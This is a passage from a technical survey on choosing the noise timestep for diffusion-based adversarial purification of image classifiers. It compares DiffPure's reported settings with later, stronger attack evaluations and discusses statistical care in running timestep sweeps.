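In one version, each feature has 32 possible values and splits into two smaller features in one of eight equivalent ways. The averaged equations then have a threshold at 29%. If the observer gives the correct value of each bottom feature a probability above 29%, the probability of being right rises at each level up the tree, and in a deep tree the class is almost certain. Below 29%, the probability falls at each level until the class is a guess with a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Near the threshold, a slight increase in noise is enough to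 turn an almost certain class into a guess, while the bottom features degrade gradually.

The same model predicts that features change together in blocks, and that the blocks are largest at the class transition. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this for both images and text. The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the transition for images later, at 0.6 to 0.7 of the process. That estimate comes from 344 starting images with 128 runs each, compared using embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The noise level differs widely between 0.5 and 0.7, so neither figure is precise enough to set a timestep.

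### Predicting when two classes merge

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, derived a way to predict the transition from the data alone. They start a reverse process from pure noise, copy the half-finished image at time t, and let the two copies continue with independent noise. The probability that both copies end in the same class is

φ(t) = ½ ∫ (g₊² + g₋²) / (g₊ + g₋) dy

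for two equally common Gaussian classes, where g₊ and g₋ are the densities of the noised value y under each class. If the classes are peaks of zero width at +1 and −1, φ equals one minus the random version's error in the earlier table, for example 88% at t* = 0.2.

Real datasets have no such formula, so Biroli and colleagues use the covariance matrix of the clean images. Its largest eigenvalue, Λ, is the variance along the direction in which the images differ most. They assume that this direction separates the classes. The classes merge when noise swamps the variation along it, which they place at

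α(t) · Λ = 1

For large Λ, σ² is about equal to Λ at this point. Biroli and colleagues trained their models on the usual 1,000-step linear schedule, so their results convert directly into timesteps.

| Classes | Image size | Λ | Predicted t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser pandas and seashores (ImageNet) | 16×16 | 3.05 | 0.33 |
| Lesser pandas and seashores (ImageNet) | 32×32 | 12.11 | 0.50 |
| Horses and cars (CIFAR-10) | 32×32 | 16.72 | 0.53 |
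| Churches and conference rooms (LSUN) | 64×64 | 60.52 | 0.64 |

Their experiments with trained diffusion models matched these predictions well. The first two rows compare the same pair of classes at two resolutions. The larger images tolerate more noise because more pixels carry evidence about the class, just as more pixels made an attacker's perturbation harder to mask with noise.

The predicted timesteps mark the middle of the transition, when much of the label information is already lost. In the Gaussian model, the two copies agree in about 77.5% of cases at this point, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions are also for pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Nie and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 91.03% at t* = 0.075 and 89.02% at 0.1, so the defence was already losing labels at a fifth of the timestep predicted for horses and cars.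 For similar classes such as cats and dogs, the direction of greatest variance may reflect lighting or background more than the animal, in which case the formula would give the wrong limit.

*The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (Handke, Stančević and colleagues, 2026) avoids that assumption by estimating how much uncertainty about the class remains at each noise level. The method compares the predictions of a diffusion model given the class with those of one that isn't, and accumulates the evidence step by step. On ImageNet, most classes became uncertain within a shared middle range of noise, but some lay well outside it. "Tiger shark" survived to higher noise levels, while "paintbrush" depended on fine detail and was lost at much lower ones. A timestep that suits the average class can therefore be too large for some classes.

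Handke and colleagues found similar differences between attributes of a single scene. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, the prompt "a wooden chair" and variants that each added one attribute. Blue walls or a black-and-white style remained identifiable at high noise, while a cat or a window was identifiable only at lower noise. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the forward-backward experiment on crops of ImageNet images in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* and found that smaller crops lost their class at lower noise levels.

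### Why face attributes tolerate more noise

Nie and colleagues used much larger timesteps for CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, where the classifier only had to decide whether a face had a given attribute. The table shows standard accuracy.

| Attribute | t* = 0.4 | t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 93.87% | 93.77% |
| Smiling | 89.78% | 87.62% |

The noise levels are about 2.0 and 3.4, or six and ten times the CIFAR-10 level at t* = 0.1. Resolution explains part of the difference from CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet diffusion model also works at 256×256 pixels, and Nie and colleagues ran it at only t* = 0.15. The task matters more. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, whereas the face classifier has only two. The purifier can change the person's identity, hair or background without changing the label. Its diffusion model was also trained only on faces, so it cannot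 turn the portrait into something else.

Raising the timestep from 0.4 to 0.5 made no measurable difference to accuracy on eyeglasses but lowered it by 2.2 points on smiling, which depends on subtler shapes around the mouth and eyes. Even at 0.4, the noise reduces accuracy. Nie and colleagues also tested an autoencoder as a purifier, and it kept 99.43% accuracy on eyeglasses and 93.55% on smiling, though it gave no protection against attack.

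Overall accuracy can also hide a large loss in a rare class. If 6% of the faces in a test set wore glasses, accuracy would still be 94% after a purifier erased every pair. The figures for eyeglasses would look much the same, so they don't prove the glasses survived. A defender needs to measure accuracy separately on faces with glasses.

### Measuring the limit without an attack

A defender can find the limit for a particular dataset, purifier and classifier from clean validation images:

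1. Choose a range of noise levels. Doubling σ from 0.125 to 2 on the [−1, 1] scale gives t* ≈ 0.035, 0.073, 0.145, 0.26 and 0.40 on the linear schedule. Add finer steps where accuracy starts to fall.
2. Purify every image about five times at each level, with fresh forward noise each time. Use the sampler and the number of denoising steps that the finished defence will use.
3. For one noised copy of each image, run the reverse process twice with different random draws.
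4. Record the accuracy, the share of repeated runs that give the same label, and the accuracy of each class. Compare them with the classifier's results on unpurified images, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the purifier.

The third step gives an estimate of label survival that needs no labels. Let q_s be the probability that a noised image came from class s. Liu, Zhang and colleagues show that an ideal reverse process returns the original label with probability

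Σ q_s²

summed over all classes. Two ideal reverse runs from the same noised image agree with exactly the same probability. Agreement therefore equals accuracy when the purifier and classifier are perfect, and both fall from 100% without noise to one in L for L equally common classes. That is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

Real purifiers and classifiers are imperfect, and the gap between agreement and accuracy helps to locate the fault. If the runs agree more often than they are right, the system is making consistent mistakes, perhaps because the purifier is biased towards certain classes or because the classifier misclassifies its output. Fine-tuning the classifier on purified images may then recover some accuracy. If accuracy is higher than agreement, the purifier is adding more variation than the noised image justifies. If both fall together, the noise has probably removed information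 about the label that a better classifier can't recover.

Two complete purifications, each with fresh forward noise, agree less often than two reverse runs from the same noised copy (79% versus 88% in the two-peak example at t* = 0.2). Comparing complete purifications measures how stable the whole defence is, but only the agreement rate between runs from a shared copy should match accuracy. If the reverse process is deterministic, two runs from the same copy always agree, so the defender has to use fresh noise, and the agreement rate is no longer directly linked to accuracy.

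The procedure needs much less compute than an attack, so it can cover far more images. Five purifications and two extra reverse runs at each of five levels make 35 runs per image, without gradients, while the PGD+EOT attack described earlier takes 4,000 at a single timestep. With 10,000 images, the standard error at 90% accuracy is about 0.3 percentage points. For a single class, the error rises to about one point on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, and to over six points at 70% accuracy on ImageNet, which has only 50 validation images per class. On ImageNet it is safer to group related classes or to look for labels that the purifier produces too often. Purifying each image repeatedly reduces the effect of the random noise but doesn't make up for a small number of images.

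The defender then decides how much accuracy to give up, say two percentage points overall and five in any class, and takes the largest t* that stays within both limits. This value is an upper limit for the search, not a recommended setting, because an attacked image can lose its label at a lower noise level than a clean one. In the two-peak example with σ = 0.5, the random reverse process sends a clean +1 to the wrong peak 3.4% of the time. If an attacker first moves the input from 1 to 0.7, the error rises to 10%.

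## Tuning one fixed timestep against a stated budget

To choose a timestep below the upper limit, defenders attack the purifier at several values and compare the results. The chosen timestep is valid only for the combination of dataset, classifier, purifier, budget and attack they tested.

### Running the sweep

1. Fix everything except t*: the dataset, the classifier, the sampler and its number of denoising steps, the budget ε, and the attack with its iterations and noise draws.
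2. Draw two separate sets of images, one for choosing the timestep and one for the final score.
3. Write down the rule for choosing. The simplest is to take the timestep with the highest robust accuracy. Another is to take the highest robust accuracy among timesteps that keep standard accuracy above a floor, say 90%.
4. Pick five to eight noise levels, evenly spaced in σ, from zero up to the limit set by the clean labels. Zero means no purification.
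5. At each level, attack the first set of images afresh. For every image, record whether the defence labels the clean version and the attacked version correctly.
6. Plot both accuracies against σ, apply the rule, and run the chosen timestep once on the second set.

The fresh attacks in step 5 take a lot of compute, but they are necessary because an attacker who knows the defence knows t*, so each timestep must be tested with perturbations made against it. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured 89.58% robust accuracy when they ran AutoAttack on the bare classifier and passed the resulting images to DiffPure, and 70.64% when they attacked the whole defence.

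The attack also has to average over enough noise draws. Nie and colleagues raised the number of draws until robust accuracy stopped falling. This took about 5 draws for the ℓ∞ attack and 20 for an attack that distorts shapes, and they used 20 throughout. A larger t* adds more noise, so it makes sense to repeat this check at the largest timestep in the sweep.

Lee and Kim report that one PGD+EOT experiment with 200 iterations, 20 noise draws and 30 network calls per purification took almost ten days on a single A100. Testing six timesteps this way would take about two months on the same GPU. A defender can reduce that time by testing widely spaced timesteps first and adding more closely spaced ones only around the best one.

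Step 6 uses σ because a plot against t* can mislead. In *Purify++*, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023) argue that variance-exploding models suit purification better than the usual kind. They add noise to two points a distance 2h apart and count them as merged once the gap between the centres is at most six standard deviations of the noise. They prove that, for small h, the merging time is of order h² on the linear schedule and of order h in the variance-exploding family. But the points merge at the same noise level, σ = h/3, in both. The theorem is therefore about how fast the two schedules add noise, and gives no reason to prefer one family at a given noise level. They also found on MNIST that nearly every timestep of the variance-exploding model worked about equally well, while only a few did in the usual model. Plotting both against σ would show how much of that difference comes from the schedules.

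### DiffPure's sweep and settings

In 2022 Nie and colleagues varied t* on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, a common image classifier. They used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. As t* grew, standard accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell under all three attacks.

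The two limits on the noise would lead us to expect this shape. An attacker can always leave an image alone, so robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy on the same images, apart from random variation. At small timesteps, the attack flips many labels, and extra noise quickly reduces that number. At larger timesteps, there are few flips left to prevent, and robust accuracy falls because standard accuracy does.

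The table lists the timesteps that Nie and colleagues used in their main results. The noise level σ is for pixels on [−1, 1].

| Dataset | Attack and budget | t* | σ | Robust accuracy reported in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 70.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.26 | 78.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | One value for AutoAttack ℓ∞ 8/255, AutoAttack ℓ2 1 and StAdv 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% |
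| ImageNet | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 40.93% |
| CelebA-HQ, eyeglasses | BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 89.47% |
| CelebA-HQ, eyeglasses | BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 90.63% |
| CelebA-HQ, smiling | BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 55.73% |
| CelebA-HQ, smiling | BPDA+EOT, ℓ∞ 16/255 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 59.12% |

Later tests did not confirm some of these scores. With PGD+EOT, Lee and Kim measured 46.84% for the setting in the first row and 79.45% for the setting in the second. In their own sweep for the ℓ∞ budget, robust accuracy peaked near 200 steps instead of 100.

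t* depends on more than the per-pixel budget. ImageNet's ℓ∞ budget is half of CIFAR-10's, but its timestep is 1.5 times as large, which is consistent with how image size affects both limits.

The timestep 0.125 is a compromise for a defender who doesn't know which of three attacks to expect. In the sweep, accuracy against StAdv was highest at 0.15, and accuracy against the other two attacks peaked at lower values. Tuning one timestep for several attacks requires a rule for combining these accuracies. If the attacker can choose any of the three attacks for each image, overall accuracy is at most the lowest of the three accuracies, here 55.0%, and a defender who expects this should tune mainly against StAdv.

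Nie and colleagues give conflicting timesteps for the first two rows. Their discussion of the sweep gives the best timestep as 0.075 for ℓ∞ and 0.1 for ℓ2, but their results tables give the reverse. They then argue that stronger perturbations need larger timesteps and conclude that the ℓ2 attack perturbs images least, which follows only if ℓ2 has the smallest timestep, as in the tables. Lee and Kim also give DiffPure's settings as 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2, and *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* does the same, so the values in the discussion are almost certainly swapped by mistake. A reader who used the discussion's ℓ∞ value would add about a quarter less noise than intended.

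### Trading standard accuracy for robust accuracy

Nie and colleagues tested timesteps of 0.075 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 against the same attack, BPDA+EOT with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so we can work out what the extra noise at 0.1 improves and what it worsens.

| t* | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 91.03% | 77.43% | 13.60 |
| 0.1 | 89.02% | 81.40% | 7.62 |

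The last column is roughly the share of images that the attack flips. Raising t* cuts this share by six points, but the extra noise destroys the labels of another two percent of images, so accuracy on attacked images rises by four points.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many inputs are attacked. If a share p of them is, overall accuracy is

A = (1 − p) · S + p · R

where S is standard accuracy and R is robust accuracy. Let ΔS be the standard accuracy lost by moving to the larger timestep and ΔR the robust accuracy gained. The two timesteps give the same overall accuracy at

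p = ΔS / (ΔS + ΔR)

which is 2.01 / (2.01 + 3.97), or 34%. Below that share the smaller timestep is better.

| Share of inputs attacked | Overall accuracy, t* = 0.075 | Overall accuracy, t* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| 10% | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| 25% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| 50% | 84.2% | 85.2% |
| 100% | 77.4% | 81.4% |

Choosing the timestep with the highest robust accuracy amounts to assuming that every input is attacked. Few deployed classifiers face anything like that, but a mistake under attack may also do more harm than an ordinary one. If it costs c times as much, the two timesteps break even where

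p / (1 − p) = ΔS / (c · ΔR)

With c = 10, the larger timestep becomes the better choice once 4.8% of inputs are attacked.

The same calculation can rule out purification. Zhang and colleagues report that an undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 95.19% standard accuracy and 0% under attack. It is more accurate overall than DiffPure at 0.075 if fewer than about 5% of inputs are attacked and all mistakes are equally serious. With Lee and Kim's figures for DiffPure at 0.1 under PGD+EOT, 90.07% standard and 46.84% robust accuracy, the break-even share rises to about 10%. These comparisons are rough because they mix results from different papers. The share p can also change after deployment, since attackers have more reason to try where attacks succeed.

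On CelebA-HQ, the same purifier gives different trade-offs for two attributes. Raising the timestep from 0.4 to 0.5 on the smiling classifier loses 2.16 points of standard accuracy and gains 3.39 of robust accuracy, which breaks even when 39% of inputs are attacked. On eyeglasses it loses 0.10 and gains 1.16, which breaks even at 8%. But the eyeglasses gain is no larger than the variation of 1.1 to 1.2 points that Nie and colleagues report for each score, so the 8% figure means little.

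A floor on standard accuracy is easier to state than a value of p, but it can hide an arbitrary choice. In the CIFAR-10 table, a floor of 90% leads to a timestep of 0.075, while a floor of 89% leads to 0.1. A defender who sets the floor after seeing the curves can justify almost any timestep, so the floor has to be set beforehand. *NADD* argues that existing purifiers use low noise levels to preserve accuracy on unattacked inputs, and that these levels limit robustness.

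### Reading small gaps as real

If a share a of N images is labelled correctly, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a) / N)

For a score of 70% on 512 images, this gives the two percentage points mentioned earlier. The difference between two scores from separate samples of that size has a standard error of 2.9 points, so a four-point gap could easily be chance.

Comparing two timesteps on the same images is more precise than using a different set for each, because an image that is hard at one timestep is usually hard at the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), written for language models, recommends such paired comparisons wherever practical because they reduce variance. Only images classified correctly at exactly one of the two timesteps affect the measured gap in accuracy. If d is the share of such images among the N tested, the standard error of a small gap is about √(d / N).

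| Share of images with different outcomes | Standard error of the gap, 512 images | Images needed for a 1-point gap to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 points | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 4,000 |
| 20% | 2.0 points | 8,000 |

Papers on purification rarely report d, so the sweep should record the result for every image. If d were 10% for DiffPure's comparison of 0.075 and 0.1, the gain of 3.97 points would be 2.8 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. But the 95% range for the gain would run from 1.2 to 6.8 points, and the break-even share of attacked inputs could be anywhere from 23% to 63%.

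The "±" beside a published score usually doesn't cover this uncertainty. Lee and Kim report the mean and standard deviation of five runs on one fixed set of 512 images. Repeated runs show how much the random noise changes the score, but not how much it would change with other images. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that the variances from these two sources add up to the total, and warns that the spread between runs on the same questions leaves out the variance from the choice of questions. Wang studies language models, but the same arithmetic applies to a randomised purifier.

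We can estimate both parts from one of Lee and Kim's results. At 100 forward steps, they measured a robust accuracy of 44.77% with a standard deviation of 1.48 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points for one run on 512 images. The choice of images must account for about 1.6 points, because 1.48² + 1.6² ≈ 2.2². Averaging five runs on the same images reduces only the variation between runs, so the standard error of the average is still about 1.8 points. With a fixed amount of computation, a defender gets a more precise estimate by attacking more images once than by attacking the same images again.

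Nie and colleagues tested their sample of 512 by scoring other groups' defences on it and comparing the results with published scores for the whole test set. They concluded that most scores barely changed and that the ranking stayed the same. But in their figures for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ attack, ten of the eleven defences scored higher on the sample. The average increase over all eleven was 1.2 points, and the largest was 3.0 points. Two defences also changed places. One led the other by 60.75% to 60.04% on the whole test set but trailed it by 61.72% to 62.11% on the sample.

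An easy sample of test images raises the scores of all timesteps together, so it does little harm to a sweep. But it distorts a comparison between a purifier scored on 512 images and another scored on all 10,000. Small gaps can still be due to chance even when the settings are scored on the same images. When Nie and colleagues drew t* at random from a narrow range around 0.1, for example, robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points, about as much as chance would produce.

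### Choosing on the images used for the final score

A timestep can win a sweep partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate its true accuracy. Suppose five timesteps are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of one point, which is roughly what 512 images give when any two timesteps differ in outcome on 10% of them. The highest score will then be 1.2 points too high on average. With 10,000 images, it will be about 0.3 points too high.

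Zhang and colleagues, for example, report the best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, and the timestep that achieved it, for four diffusion lengths from 25 to 200 steps. The best timesteps all lie between 0.30 and 0.32 of the process, so the choice looks stable. The scores, from 88.07% to 89.35%, are still slightly too high as estimates for new images. They also come from an attack on the classifier alone, which is a much larger reason for caution. DiffPure's scores may be too high for the same reason, because its sweep and its headline scores probably use the same smaller sample of 512 test images.

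Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured the effect in a related setting. They had to choose when to stop adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist attacks by training it on attacked images. Robust error on the CIFAR-10 test set was 46.7% when they chose the stopping point on that same set, and 46.9% when they chose it on 1,000 images held out from the training set. The bias was only 0.2 points, but they still objected that choosing on the test set leaks information from it, and they urged others to use validation sets. Their result doesn't show that the bias is equally small with 512 images.

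The images used to choose t* shouldn't come from the training data of the classifier or the diffusion model. A classifier labels its own training images more accurately than new ones, so accuracy would look too high at every timestep, and the peak could move. If the models were trained on the whole training set, as public models usually are, the simplest solution is to split the test set, for example into 1,000 images for the sweep and another 1,000 or more for the final score.

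Lee and Kim say that properly validating these settings is impossible in general, because nobody trains diffusion models on adversarial examples. But a defender can create adversarial examples from held-out images and validate against those. This validation cannot show that the chosen timestep suits an attack the defender didn't try.

### Carrying a timestep to another classifier

Purification is meant to work with any classifier, and Nie and colleagues used a timestep of 0.15 for all three of their ImageNet classifiers. Robust accuracy was 40.93% for a ResNet-50, 44.39% for a WideResNet-50-2 and 43.18% for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. The defence works with all three at the same timestep, but without a sweep for each we can't tell whether 0.15 is best for any of them.

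The best timestep can be zero when the classifier already resists attacks. Lee and Kim placed a purifier in front of two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked the combination with PGD+EOT at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy.

| Classifier | No purification | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with TRADES, a standard adversarial training method | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
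| Trained by Gowal and colleagues with generated images | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

Purifying with 100 steps greatly improves an ordinary classifier, which has no robust accuracy without purification. The stronger of these two classifiers loses almost 11 points at 100 steps and 16 at 200. The TRADES classifier's drop at 100 steps is within sampling error, but neither classifier gained from purification.

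Nie and colleagues had instead reported in 2022 that feeding purified images to an adversarially trained classifier improved robust accuracy against AutoAttack. Lee and Kim point out that this result relied on a less effective way of computing the attack's gradients. With their own attack, they found more of the purifier's weaknesses, and on that evidence the combination is worse than the adversarially trained classifier alone.

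Part of the loss must come from noise destroying the image content that identifies the label, since that happens with any classifier. The rest may arise because these classifiers were trained on attacked images, not purified ones, and purification changes an image much more than those attacks do. Lee and Kim didn't test this explanation. If it is right, fine-tuning the classifiers on purified images should recover some of the accuracy but would also change the best timestep, so the defender would have to repeat the sweep.

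## How the attack used for tuning changes the best timestep

The sweep that gave DiffPure its timestep of 0.1 used an attack that later work showed to be weak. Stronger attacks have since cut DiffPure's ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10 by more than a third. In two sweeps that used these stronger attacks, more noise worked better, at 150 to 200 steps out of 1,000.

### How DiffPure's score fell

Li and colleagues compare their result for DiffPure at 100 steps with four earlier ones. All five are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

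| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 45.83% |

Standard accuracy was between 90% and 91% in every row, but the rows don't all use the same classifier. The 71.29% and 51.13% figures are for WideResNet-70-16, and the corresponding figures for the smaller WideResNet-28-10 are 70.64% and 46.84%.

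Lee and Kim also ran several attacks on one purifier with the smaller classifier, which lets us compare the attacks more directly. In four of the rows below, the attacker computes gradients through a shortened reverse process, but the defence takes 100 denoising steps in every row.

| Attack | Source of the attacker's gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Simple stand-in for the purifier | 81.45% |
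| PGD+EOT | Adjoint method, as in the 2022 evaluation | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened reverse process | 63.60% |
| PGD+EOT | Shortened reverse process, 4 steps | 62.93% |
| PGD+EOT | Shortened reverse process, 10 steps | 50.12% |
| PGD+EOT | Shortened reverse process, 20 steps | 46.84% |

The last three rows differ only in how closely the attacker's copy follows the real purifier, and that alone is worth 16 points.

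Li and colleagues computed gradients through all 100 steps. Doubling the noise draws to 40 gave 45.64% and doubling the iterations to 400 gave 46.16%, so more computation did not strengthen this attack. Some later attacks did better.

DiffPure's other scores changed much less. For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Lee and Kim's score is slightly above the original. On ImageNet, the score fell from 40.93% to 38.71%, although they could run only 20 attack iterations instead of 200. The 2022 attacks therefore overstated robustness on CIFAR-10 far more for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2. This means DiffPure's two timesteps, 0.1 and 0.075, were chosen using attacks of unequal quality.

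### Why the early gradients misled

An attacker needs to know how a small change to the input affects the classifier's loss after purification. Computing this effect exactly means working backwards through every call to the denoising network. Storing the intermediate results for 100 calls takes more memory than a graphics processor usually has, so early evaluations approximated the effect.

BPDA usually treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. This is nearly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but *Shared Vulnerabilities* found it far from true of diffusion purifiers, which make large structured changes even to clean images. Liu and Wei trace the method to the assumption that purification brings an attacked image close to clean data, but they found that it moved the image further from its clean original.

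The adjoint method computes gradients by solving a second differential equation, without storing intermediate results. It is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim isolated the solver's error by using a deterministic purifier with only ten steps, few enough to compute the gradient directly. Robust accuracy was 70.47% against the attack using the adjoint method and 35.96% against the attack using the direct gradient.

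A correct gradient can still be too noisy to use. According to Li and colleagues, the evaluation by Chen and colleagues computed full gradients but used too few iterations or noise draws. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also found faults in the full-gradient code used in earlier evaluations. One fault was a rounding error that made the backward pass call the network at slightly different diffusion times from the forward pass.

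All of these faults make the attack less successful, so they raise the measured robust accuracy. The best timestep changes when the size of this increase depends on how much noise the purifier adds. An equal increase at every timestep would leave it unchanged.

### Where later sweeps put the best timestep

The table compares three sweeps on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Sweep | Attack | Reverse process | Range of forward steps | Best timestep |
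|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Random, 100 steps at t* = 0.1 | Up to at least 150 | 100 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD+EOT, direct gradients | Random and deterministic, 5 steps | 30 to 300 | 200 |
| Li and colleagues | PGD+EOT, direct gradients | Deterministic, 5 steps | 100 to 150 | 150, the largest tested |

Going from 100 to 200 steps more than doubles the noise level σ, from 0.34 to 0.72. But the attack is only one of several things that changed between these sweeps.

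How much the extra noise helps depends on the reverse process. When Lee and Kim went from 100 to 200 forward steps, robust accuracy rose from 44.77% to 50.43% with the random reverse process and from 37.15% to 51.29% with the deterministic one. The random process was clearly better at 100 steps, but the two were about equal at 200, so a defender who picks the reverse process at one timestep may pick the wrong one for another.

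The number of reverse steps also matters, mainly for the random version. When Li and colleagues kept 100 forward steps but cut the random reverse process from 100 steps to 5, standard accuracy fell from 90.49% to 68.75% and robust accuracy from 45.83% to 31.25%. The deterministic version kept a robust accuracy of 41% to 42% even with a single step. Lee and Kim's 44.77% is for a random process with the same nominal 100 forward and 5 reverse steps that gave Li and colleagues 31.25%. The two groups may have added different amounts of fresh noise when skipping steps, which would also shift the best timestep.

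Li and colleagues stopped their sweep at 150 steps, while robust accuracy was still rising, so their results show no peak. Their last three scores, for 130 to 150 steps, are within 1.2 points of each other, which is too close to rank on 512 images. The 6.9-point rise from 100 to 150 steps is more convincing.

A large timestep can also score well because gradients are harder to compute through a longer diffusion process. *DiffAttack* (2023) tested several diffusion lengths under its own, stronger attack and reports that short diffusion was vulnerable and a moderate length worked best. The paper argues that gradients are easier to compute through a short process, while a long one loses too much standard accuracy. If so, part of the benefit of extra noise could disappear once attackers compute better gradients.

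Lee and Kim's results at 200 steps give some reason for this worry. Using more denoising steps in the attack, which should bring it closer to the real defence, sometimes made it less successful. The sweep by Li and colleagues is less likely to have this problem because its gradients ran through only five deterministic steps. Liu and Wei also found that robust accuracy was still rising at t* = 0.15 against an attacker who knew all the noise. The evidence that 150 steps beats 100 under ℓ∞ attacks is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for 200 is weaker.

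### Why a stronger attack might favour more noise

One possible mechanism follows from how robust accuracy is built up. It is an inference, not a published result. Write robust accuracy as

R = S − F

where S is standard accuracy and F is the share of images that the attack flips from right to wrong. If a weaker attack flips only a fraction k of the images that the strong one flips, robust accuracy becomes

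R = S − k · F

When k is small, extra noise helps less but lowers standard accuracy just as much, so the best timestep should be smaller. The table applies this to the sweep by Li and colleagues. The last column is hypothetical and assumes an attack with k = 0.2 at every timestep.

| Forward steps | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Flipped by the attack | Robust accuracy if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
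| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% | 50.2% | 82.3% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% | 47.5% | 81.7% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% | 42.0% | 81.4% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% | 41.0% | 81.2% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% | 38.9% | 80.1% |

The best timestep is 150 steps under the strong attack and 100 under the hypothetical weak one. The two timesteps perform equally well at k = 0.40, because going from 100 to 150 steps lowers standard accuracy by 4.5 points and reduces flips by 11.4 points.

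Attacks made without access to the purifier are a real example of a small k. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with three attacks that only query the defence and one that transfers images made against the bare classifier. Standard accuracy was 93.93%, and the lowest accuracy under any of the four attacks was 91.49%, so more noise could gain at most 2.4 points against them. Lee and Kim measured 34.30% on the same dataset under a white-box attack, PGD+EOT, at t* = 0.075.

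Guidance steers the reverse process back towards the input, which protects the label but can also preserve the perturbation, much as a smaller timestep does. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a guided purifier, with two measures of similarity to the input.

| Guidance | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
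| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Under BPDA, guidance appears to reduce robustness very little, so a defender would choose structural similarity as the guidance metric for its standard accuracy. Testing with PGD+EOT shows that this guidance removes most of the protection.

Another result from Lee and Kim counts against the mechanism. If k were the same at every timestep, the gap between a weak and a strong attack would be (1 − k) · F, which shrinks as noise increases. But they found that the scores for AutoAttack and PGD+EOT moved further apart as the number of forward steps grew, so AutoAttack must have lost effectiveness faster than PGD+EOT.

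A widening gap also reverses the prediction about the best timestep. The AutoAttack curve equals the PGD+EOT curve plus a growing gap, so it is still rising where the PGD+EOT curve peaks. Tuning this purifier with AutoAttack would therefore lead to the same timestep as tuning with PGD+EOT, or a larger one.

Replacing AutoAttack with PGD+EOT therefore can't explain why the best timestep rose from 100 to 200 steps. The adjoint gradients may explain it, since Lee and Kim ran both attacks with direct gradients. The five-step reverse process may also explain it. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because AutoAttack had 100 iterations and PGD+EOT had 200. Whether a better attack raises or lowers the best timestep depends on the timesteps at which its additional successes occur, which a defender has to measure.

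### Attacks with a larger or smaller budget

A weak attack misses harmful perturbations that lie within the budget. A wrong budget is a separate problem, because it excludes perturbations the real attacker can use or includes ones the attacker can't.

In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 4/255 instead of 8/255. Standard accuracy was 90.98%, and robust accuracy was 69.80% under PGD+EOT and 66.62% under their own attack. Both robust accuracies are over 20 points higher than the 45.83% that Li and colleagues measured at 8/255, though the two evaluations differ in more than the budget.

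At 100 forward steps, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, measured 83.79% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and Li and colleagues measured 60.8% with a budget of 1.0. Li and colleagues also used a larger classifier and 20 noise draws instead of 5, so the budget may not account for the whole difference.

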